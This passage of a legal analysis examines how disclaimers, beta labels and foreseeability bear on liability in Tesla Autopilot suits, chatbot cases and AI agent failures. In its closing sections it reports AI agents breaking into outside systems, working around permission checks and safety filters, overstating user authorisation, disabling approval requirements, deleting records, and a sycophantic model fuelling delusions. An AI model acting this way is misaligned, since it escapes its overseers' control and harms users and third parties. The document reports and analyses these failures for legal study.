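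Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the cap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems had stalled in committee that March.

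### What the beta label did in the case

The beta label played only a small part in *Benavides*, and it was the victims' side that raised it. They argued that Tesla had failed to warn adequately that Autopilot was "still in Beta". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida listed this as one of three alleged failures to warn, along with the inaccessible manual and the weak attention alerts. Judge Bloom let the warning claim go to trial because of the manual and never decided whether the beta message was adequate. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, conceded that she had no study showing that Tesla's "Autosteer Beta message" confused drivers.

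When Tesla listed its warnings after the trial, it cited the manual, the conditions that McGee accepted on the touchscreen and the alerts during the drive, but it did not mention the word "beta". Tesla also argued that nothing showed which theory of liability the jury had accepted, so nobody can say whether the label affected the verdict. The case is strong evidence that a company can owe large damages for a product with beta features, but it doesn't show how much a prominent, well-explained beta label would have helped.

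The victims also used Tesla's continuing development of Autopilot against it. Musk had acknowledged that Tesla used data from customers to improve the software. In support of punitive damages, the victims argued that Tesla left known problems unfixed so that its cars could gather more data. Developers often justify early releases by what they learn from users, but a jury could find that explanation damning if the developer already knew about the danger.

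### Regulators looked past the label

"Full Self-Driving Beta", a more ambitious Tesla system that also handles city streets, was subject to the ordinary law on safety defects despite its "beta" label and drivers' agreement to supervise it. In February 2023, Tesla recalled the software in about 363,000 vehicles at the request of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA had found that cars might drive straight on from a turn-only lane, or enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping fully. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but fixed the software with an online update. In 2024, it renamed the system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which at least tells drivers that they have to supervise it.

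In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls had not kept drivers attentive and that its name encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Cummings thought the changes would probably have prevented the crash, because the car would have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day. NHTSA counted 20 more crashes after the recall and opened a new investigation into whether the fix was adequate.

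In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading advertising for calling its products "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla stated on its website that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous, but the department responded that this disclaimer contradicted the names and did not cure the violation. In December 2025, after an administrative judge ruled against Tesla, the department threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, which Claims Journal (2026) called a "sales halt".

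### Is a warned driver responsible?

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He knew that he had to watch the road, had stopped at the same sign dozens of times, and was pressing the accelerator, so, in Tesla's words, no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'". Tesla also argued that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that a company that has to pay for the crashes they cause may stop offering the feature.

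Tesla won two jury trials over Autopilot in 2023, and its warnings seem to have helped in the first. Justine Hsu had sued after her car hit a kerb on a city street. Jurors told Reuters afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car could not drive itself, and they blamed the driver's inattention. Later that year, a California jury sided with Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway at 65 miles per hour and hit a tree, killing Lee and badly injuring two passengers. Teslarati reported that Tesla blamed human error, noted that Lee had been drinking, and disputed whether Autopilot was on, so the verdict is weak evidence about warnings.

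Warnings can also protect a company from punitive damages even if they don't defeat the whole claim. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow such damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Tesla argued that this ruling should have controlled *Benavides*, which may be one of its better arguments on appeal.

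Marketing can cancel a warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), a drug company warned doctors that an antibiotic had a rare and fatal side effect, but promoted the drug so heavily that they prescribed it anyway. The California Supreme Court held that overpromotion can nullify an otherwise adequate warning. Tesla answers that McGee never heard Musk's statements, and that many of them concerned future cars. But Bloom reasoned that whether the danger was obvious depends on what a reasonable consumer would have known, not on what McGee himself had heard. A developer that advertised a scheduling agent as needing no supervision would have the same problem if it later relied on a "research preview" label as a warning.

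Tesla's causation argument has some force against the claim that the car should have braked by itself. The company's tests suggested that no 2019 model would have avoided the crash, and braking for every object beside the road could cause other accidents. The argument is weaker against the claim that Tesla should have done more to control how drivers used Autopilot. Tesla had recorded 23 strikeouts by McGee, who kept switching the system back on. A longer suspension would not have made Autopilot less useful to attentive drivers, though nobody can be sure McGee would have driven more carefully without Autopilot.

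Buyers who sue over the marketing itself face a different obstacle, which is proving that they saw it. In 2026, Tesla told a federal appeals court in California that there was no proof that every buyer in a class had seen its disputed claim about self-driving, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. The court then broke up the class, as Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reported. Bloom had likewise dismissed the *Benavides* victims' claim for negligent misrepresentation, because they had never relied on anything Tesla said. The victims could still use Tesla's statements to show why its warnings were inadequate, so bystanders can use misleading marketing as evidence even if they never saw it.

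Defendants may find it risky to leave such evidence to a jury. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, expect disclaimers and service labels to lose most of their practical effect in AI cases long before the verdict, because jurors focus on whether the company could have prevented the harm. They are defence lawyers and have an interest in alarming their clients, but *Benavides* fits their description. Tesla has since settled another suit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

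## How have courts treated disclaimers in chatbot cases?

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, is the clearest example of warnings helping a chatbot developer win. The man who read the false statement had seen the warnings and did not believe the statement. Companies have done worse in Canada and Germany when they argued that people should have checked what a chatbot told them. American suits over deaths and injuries are instead about whether the developer designed the chatbot dangerously. The leading ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, did not depend on a disclaimer.

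### A false accusation that its reader did not believe

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got accurate summaries. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read it, but after two more attempts it produced a summary anyway. According to that summary, the foundation had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real complaint contained no such accusation, and Riehl realised within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up. Walters sued OpenAI.

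Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. A statement can be defamatory only if a reader would take it as fact, and she held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's output that way. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Its terms told users to check output for accuracy and not to rely on it as their only source, according to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In response to Riehl's request, ChatGPT had also warned him that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit he was asking about began.

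Walters argued that the warnings counted against OpenAI. In a filing quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he reasoned that a company that "tells its users repeatedly that its statements are not reliable" must know it is spreading falsehoods. Any developer that uses an early-stage label faces the same argument.

Cason rejected it. Walters was a public figure, so he had to show "actual malice", which in this case meant that someone at OpenAI knew the particular statement about him was probably false. General knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not enough. He could not show negligence either. In Cason's view, if releasing a chatbot that sometimes errs were negligent in itself, OpenAI would be liable however much care it took, which would amount to strict liability. OpenAI's expert had called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading",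 and Walters offered no evidence to rebut this. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the suit was too weak to offer other courts much guidance. Riehl was close to an ideal reader for OpenAI, since he knew the foundation, knew that chatbots invent things and had just watched this one contradict itself. The case would have been much harder for OpenAI if an employer had believed a similar accusation and turned Walters down for a job. A trial court's decision also doesn't bind other courts. Goldman adds that if general disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, all lawsuits of this type will fail.

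AEI welcomes the ruling because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to verify what they publish. The argument is reasonable for journalists but less convincing for developers, because a warning costs far less than a more accurate model. A developer that could win on the warning alone would have less reason to pay for the better model. Cason relied on OpenAI's technical work as well as its warnings, so her ruling doesn't establish that warnings alone are enough. But Goldman points out that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

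OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", but the warnings that mattered in *Walters* concerned factual errors, not the product's stage of development. Those warnings worked by changing what a reader believed. A warning can't work that way for the clinic, because its scheduling agent deletes appointments whatever the receptionist believes. Cason's reasoning on negligence is more useful to the agent's developer, who could argue that knowing about a failure rate is not carelessness. The patient would have to respond by identifying a specific precaution that the developer left out, such as a confirmation step, whereas Walters identified none.

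### Air Canada's chatbot

After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The site's chatbot said, and Moffatt believed, that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but refused a refund.

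In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

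Air Canada made two arguments that resemble a disclaimer. It said Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It also argued that its contract terms protected it. That defence failed because Air Canada described the terms without producing them, so Rivers never decided whether they would have protected the airline.

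The decision also doesn't mention any warning on the chatbot about errors, so it is weak evidence of how much a prominent warning would have helped Air Canada. Even a good warning might not have helped much, since customers reasonably expect an airline to know its own refund policy. The case concerned a business that used a chatbot, not the developer of the underlying AI model. In the clinic example, the clinic would be closest to Air Canada's position if its agent gave a patient the wrong time for a treatment.

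### German courts on checking the answer

German courts have twice rejected the idea that people should discount a statement because an AI system wrote it. The first case began in August 2025, when Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted on X a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included the campaign group Campact, which denied receiving any and obtained an order against xAI from Hamburg's regional court, heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported.

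LG Hamburg (2025) held that AI authorship made no difference because users of X would still read Grok's posts as factual claims, especially since Grok described its statements as based on facts. The court also held that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on Grok's account. xAI had a chance to show that the claim about Campact was true but offered no evidence.

A Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), looked more closely at the user's duty to check. Two related publishing companies complained about Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. When someone typed in a publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It also tied the publishers to unrelated companies, although none of the linked web pages did.

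Google argued that users could follow the overview's links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a company normally remains liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply that rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that its content might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Developers of AI agents face the same problem, because they market their products as saving time while their terms ask customers to supervise them.

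Both rulings were preliminary injunctions, which order a party to stop doing something while a dispute continues. German law allows such orders without proof of carelessness, so neither court had to decide how much care the company had taken or whether it owed damages. The Munich judges left open whether Google's duty to check an overview might begin only once someone complained, because the publishers had complained. The effect of a clear warning remains undecided in Germany too, because Google had shown users none in the overview.

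### Is a chatbot a product?

In American injury suits, what the user believed matters much less if the court treats the chatbot as a product. The plaintiff can then argue that the developer designed it badly, and under section 18 of the *Restatement*, a disclaimer can't bar an injured person's claim. If the court treats the chatbot only as a service, the plaintiff usually has to prove negligence, and the developer has more room to argue about the terms.

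The most important ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had started using Character.AI, an app for talking with AI characters, when he was 14. The defendants, who included the company's founders and Google, asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling contains no findings about what happened.

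Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app, withdrew from his family, and exchanged sexual and romantic messages with its characters. She claimed that many characters insisted they were real people and that some presented themselves as licensed therapists. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. Garcia also alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by Character.AI's two founders, citing Google's safety and fairness policies. If true, this would be evidence that the danger was foreseeable before Character.AI existed.

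Florida's courts have no fixed definition of a product. The examples in the rule they follow are physical objects, such as a car and a water heater. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas or words as products, and earlier courts dismissed product liability claims over violence that video games had supposedly inspired. Courts have disagreed about apps. A California court called Facebook a service, while a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product in a case where a driver allegedly distracted by it hit someone.

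Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app's design, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia's complaints about the design included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to filter out indecent content. Conversations with the characters may have harmed Garcia's son, but in Conway's view they were possible only because of the alleged defects.

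This approach suits agents even better than chatbots. When an agent deletes a clinic's appointments, a patient can complain about an action rather than an idea or expression. The developer could still argue that its agent is a service, but it would be harder to argue that the deletion is speech.

The defendants had also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, argues that the First Amendment does protect chatbot output, and that most injury claims would then probably fail. If so, developers would seldom need a disclaimer to defeat those claims.

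Conway did not decide whether any disclaimer was valid, but she dealt with two related points. Garcia claimed that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. The defendants replied that she hadn't alleged a habit of reading warnings, but Conway held that she didn't need to. Conway also let Garcia, who had cancelled any contract her son made as a minor, seek repayment of what the company had gained from him. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, so developers with many teenage users can't rely on their terms of service.

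Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed, but no jury heard them. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). The court filings contained no admission of liability. The allegations that the app was defective and that it caused the death therefore remain unproven.

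### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

OpenAI faces a larger group of suits in California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered that one court manage twelve cases together, and recommended San Francisco. His order, which concerned only procedure, also paused the cases until a new judge took over and barred challenges to the complaints in the meantime.

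The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT fed users' delusions, encouraged suicidal thinking and made people psychologically dependent on it. They blame features such as a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike expressions of empathy, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels. The plaintiffs' lawyers say in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* that the suits arise from GPT-4o, a model that received an excessively flattering update OpenAI had to withdraw in 2025. The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of rushing ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. If they prove that, a label telling users the product was unfinished would do little to help OpenAI and might even support the accusation.

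*California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service". The article also says that plaintiffs may have to identify a feasible safer design, which is difficult because developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular sentence. This problem is more serious for a claim about one bad answer than for a claim about stored memories or missing age checks, which are design choices that engineers could change.

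The best-known of the twelve cases is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his self-destructive thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Calvert's summary of its answer, the company pointed to Adam's existing problems and its own safety measures, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to help such as crisis hotlines and trusted people more than 100 times.

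OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, citing the clause under which customers use ChatGPT at their own risk. It argued that Adam had broken the terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent while under 18, using it for self-harm, and getting around its safeguards.

The own-risk clause is the weaker argument because of the *Tunkl* ruling on hospital releases and because Adam was a minor. The argument that Adam broke OpenAI's rules doesn't need a valid contract, because a user's misuse can count against an injury claim without one. However, a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is evidence that OpenAI expected some people to use it that way.

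The figure of 100 referrals could also help either side. It suggests that the safeguards often worked, but also that the system had detected signs of danger more than 100 times while the conversations continued. The jury in *Benavides* heard similar evidence about the driver's repeated Autopilot strikeouts.

In another of the twelve cases, ChatGPT user Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank that represents Adams's estate sued in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's paranoid beliefs. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, where OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because it overlapped with the state case. Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT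 failed to guard against harm to others was not necessarily the same issue as whether it encouraged self-harm.

Seeborg's ruling was procedural, but the difference he noted also matters for disclaimers. OpenAI could try to use its terms against Soelberg's estate, but his acceptance of them does not bind his mother's estate. OpenAI is more likely to dispute that it owed a duty to victims like her. It did so in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

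Many defendants will settle before a court rules on the disclaimers in their terms. Ulmer and colleagues observe that a company with a winning legal argument may still have to hand over its internal test results and risk assessments before a court accepts that argument. If the developer knew about a fault before release, those documents may be the most damaging part of the case.

### Faulty advice and promises of safety

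Disclaimers have a better chance against claims about bad advice. In July 2026, the owner of a bridal design business sued OpenAI in federal court in California (*Craddock v. OpenAI*). According to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), she alleges that she paid for a premium subscription, asked ChatGPT to draft confidentiality agreements and sent them to manufacturers. She claims that the agreements were defective and left her designs exposed, and that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a capable business assistant without warning that its advice was unreliable.

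Her losses are commercial, so she lacks the special protection that American law gives people with physical injuries. OpenAI can also point to the instruction in its terms to check the output. She also questioned ChatGPT's truthfulness herself, during a session that lasted from midnight until 5 a.m., and had it "sign" contracts promising to tell the truth, which she now wants the court to enforce against OpenAI. *Moffatt* gives her some support, since Rivers held a company responsible for its chatbot's statements. But Air Canada's chatbot was explaining the airline's own refund policy, and Moffatt had no reason to doubt it.

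Robin Feldman, a law professor who spoke to the Daily Journal, expects the court to ask whether OpenAI gave warnings and whether they were sufficient. Feldman distinguishes a general notice that AI makes mistakes from a specific one, such as a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor. A notice about legal drafting, shown when ChatGPT produced the agreement, would be much stronger evidence than a sentence in the terms.

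State governments are suing OpenAI over its marketing. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They also accuse the company of falsely calling ChatGPT trustworthy and reliable, and of rushing from one model release to the next with too little testing. Several allegations concern AI agents that committed computer crimes, and Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests these agents.

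The states never accepted OpenAI's terms and, unlike Walters, they don't have to show that a particular user misunderstood a warning. OpenAI can still cite its disclaimers as evidence that it told the public the truth. The states would presumably reply, as California's motor vehicle regulator did to Tesla, that a disclaimer doesn't cure misleading advertising.

### Which claims a disclaimer can defeat

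A chatbot disclaimer is most effective when the claim depends on someone believing the output. In *Walters*, a disclaimer helped defeat a defamation claim, but the reader was also sceptical and the plaintiff had lost nothing. A disclaimer could plausibly defeat a negligent advice claim like the one in *Craddock* too, if the warning was specific and the customer saw it. *Moffatt* and the German cases don't rule that out, because none of those companies had put a clear warning next to the false statement.

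Courts have not yet decided whether a disclaimer can defeat a claim that a chatbot's design caused a death or injury, and the ruling in *Garcia* and the orders by Murphy and Seeborg left the question open. Under ordinary product liability principles, OpenAI's terms should give it little protection against the Raine family's claims and none against those of Adams's estate. A beta label would not strengthen the company's better defences, which are that ChatGPT is not a product, that its output is protected speech, and that something else caused the deaths.

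## When is an alignment failure foreseeable?

An alignment failure is legally foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have expected that general kind of failure to cause that kind of harm, even without predicting the particular accident. Many failures that AI developers now measure before release meet this test. The harder dispute is usually whether the developer knew enough to prevent them.

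### The kind of harm, not its exact course

In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), postal workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, its paraffin vapour exploded, and the boy was severely burned. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the foreseeable risk of a child being burned by a lamp was enough for liability, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

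A year later, in *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing*, the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result. A worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten liquid. The liquid splashed nobody, but a minute or two later a chemical reaction threw it out of the vat and burned Doughty. The judges said the employer should have foreseen splashing, but they treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. If they had described the risk as burns from hot liquid, Doughty would probably have won.

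California judges, who are hearing many of the suits against OpenAI, start by describing the risk in broad terms. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a motorist died after hitting the truck. To decide whether the company owed a duty of care, the state's Supreme Court considered the general risks of stopping beside a freeway. The details of the collision mattered to the jury's decision about whether the driver had been careless.

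The same choice arises with the clinic's scheduling agent, which took a destructive shortcut in 1 test run out of 200:

| Description of the failure | Could the developer foresee it? | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model will sometimes go wrong | Certainly | None, short of not releasing it |
| The model may take harmful shortcuts | Yes, from published research | Test for shortcuts and monitor use |
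| The agent may delete appointments to clear a backlog | Yes, from its own tests | Ask before deleting; keep deleted records for a month |
| The agent will delete this clinic's records on Tuesday | No | None beyond those above |

The third description is the most useful to a court because the developer could have known it in advance and acted on it. The first description is too broad because it makes every accident foreseeable, and the last is so specific that no accident would qualify.

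The patient also has to show that illness was a foreseeable kind of harm, since the tests revealed only deleted records. If the developer supplies a scheduling agent to clinics, an empty diary would obviously lead to missed treatment. If a clinic adapted a coding agent to run its diary, the developer could more plausibly argue that it foresaw lost files but not a sick patient.

### What the developer knew or should have known

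A developer can't plead ignorance of what a reasonable developer would have known, so publicly known failures count against it even if nobody at the company had read about them. Developers train their models in similar ways, so one company's published failure gives the others some notice. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that their models had broken into other companies' systems. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, if such breaches become more frequent, it could be easier to argue that they were foreseeable.

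A developer's own earlier incidents are stronger evidence that a failure was foreseeable. American courts generally admit them to show that a company had notice of a danger, if they resemble the accident in dispute. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal impact, but they could still count as notice if a similar action later injured someone.

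Developers also turn incidents into tests. After an OpenAI agent compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, OpenAI built a test of whether its models would attack computers outside their assigned task. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting on its models' tendency to publish harmful material in public software registries (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, contents list). A developer that has written a test for a specific failure can hardly claim that it could not have imagined that failure.

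Test results are usually the best evidence because they show what the developer knew. But a clean result doesn't rule out rare failures. If an agent takes a destructive shortcut in 1 run out of 200, a developer that runs it 200 times has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure, and would need about 600 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A court would probably expect those extra runs if they were cheap and 10,000 customers were about to use the agent every day. EU law has a separate, stricter test of what a manufacturer could have discovered.

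Developers who can't predict a single run of an agent can still measure how often a class of runs goes wrong, much as an insurer can estimate next year's house fires without knowing which houses will burn. This is a response to the objection, which developers can raise, that agents choose their own steps and so nobody can list in advance everything they might do. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that an AI system's autonomy obscures the foreseeability and intent on which traditional legal rules depend, and that courts should instead examine observable features, such as the system's safety architecture.

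Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a defendant can't escape liability by saying that the AI itself was to blame, the Independent Tribune explains. The defendant can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, is a good test of these principles because the company published an account of what it knew. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

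The problem came from how OpenAI trains its models. A model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

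Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also questions about suicide and health. The company then gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing model. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. However, none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy.

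Expert testers also talked to the model. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because users had reacted positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so users had no particular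 reason to be careful.

Sycophancy itself was foreseeable. OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its own published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had also reported that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. A developer that starts rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings should therefore expect some flattery. Testing for sycophancy before release was an obvious precaution.

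OpenAI might argue that other developers did not block releases over sycophancy either, but common practice is only evidence of reasonable care, not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

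It is less clear whether OpenAI should have foreseen serious psychological injury. The company says that people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice less often a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. But it was already testing the model's answers about suicide, so it knew that some vulnerable people used ChatGPT.

On 2 May, OpenAI publicly connected sycophancy with mental health and emotional over-reliance, so it could no longer say that the link had not occurred to it. Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* summarises one of the California suits from the plaintiff's side. Jacob Irwin alleges that GPT-4o's design led him to believe he had found a way to bend space-time. He spent 63 days in hospital between May and August 2025. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by then, so Irwin would have to show that the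 remaining version was also defective and made him ill. But he could use the 2 May post as evidence of what OpenAI knew during most of that period.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when other results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase and to describe known limitations when it announces smaller updates.

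American courts usually don't accept later safety improvements as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's rule does not cover strict product liability, which is one of Irwin's claims. OpenAI's account of what its testers noticed before the release isn't a safety improvement, so the rule may not keep it out of a negligence case either.

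### System cards

A developer publishes a system card with a model to report how it tested the model and what faults it found. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. It made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but always left a safe way to finish the task. It then repeated the tests with a "confirmation policy", which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get this policy by default.

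| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI also repeated its simulation of staff coding sessions, running both models on 54,218 tasks. Its monitor flagged Astra 34 times (0.063 percent of tasks) and Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, defined as level 3 or above on its scale. In one case, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour and repair failing code. Astra gave the helper every available permission across its connected systems and switched off the requirement to approve each action.

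Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, lists failures the company found while monitoring its own use of the model. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, occasionally by overstating what the user had authorised. It very rarely launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These failures occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. This rate doesn't show that Mythos is safer than Astra, because Anthropic counted completions in ordinary internal use, while OpenAI counted simulated tasks and deliberately difficult tests.

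One purpose of system cards is to warn users, but they do this badly. Anthropic's is more than 200 pages long, and no receptionist will read it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is a short version of the Astra card, but a customer would learn from it only that Astra is less likely than Sol to cause data loss, not how often either model does so. A large hospital group with technical staff could use the full card to decide which permissions to withhold, but the clinic probably could not.

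System cards are also evidence of what the developer knew, and they are much stronger for this purpose. Plaintiffs can generally use a company's own statements against it. OpenAI's definition of level 3 is especially awkward for the company because it covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the danger was obvious to users when its own monitor had counted 34 examples of level 3 behaviour.

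OpenAI could fairly object that the rates come from artificial tests and don't measure how often customers are harmed. That objection would matter when a court weighs the burden of a precaution, but it is weaker on foreseeability, because the patient only has to show that the developer knew about this kind of failure.

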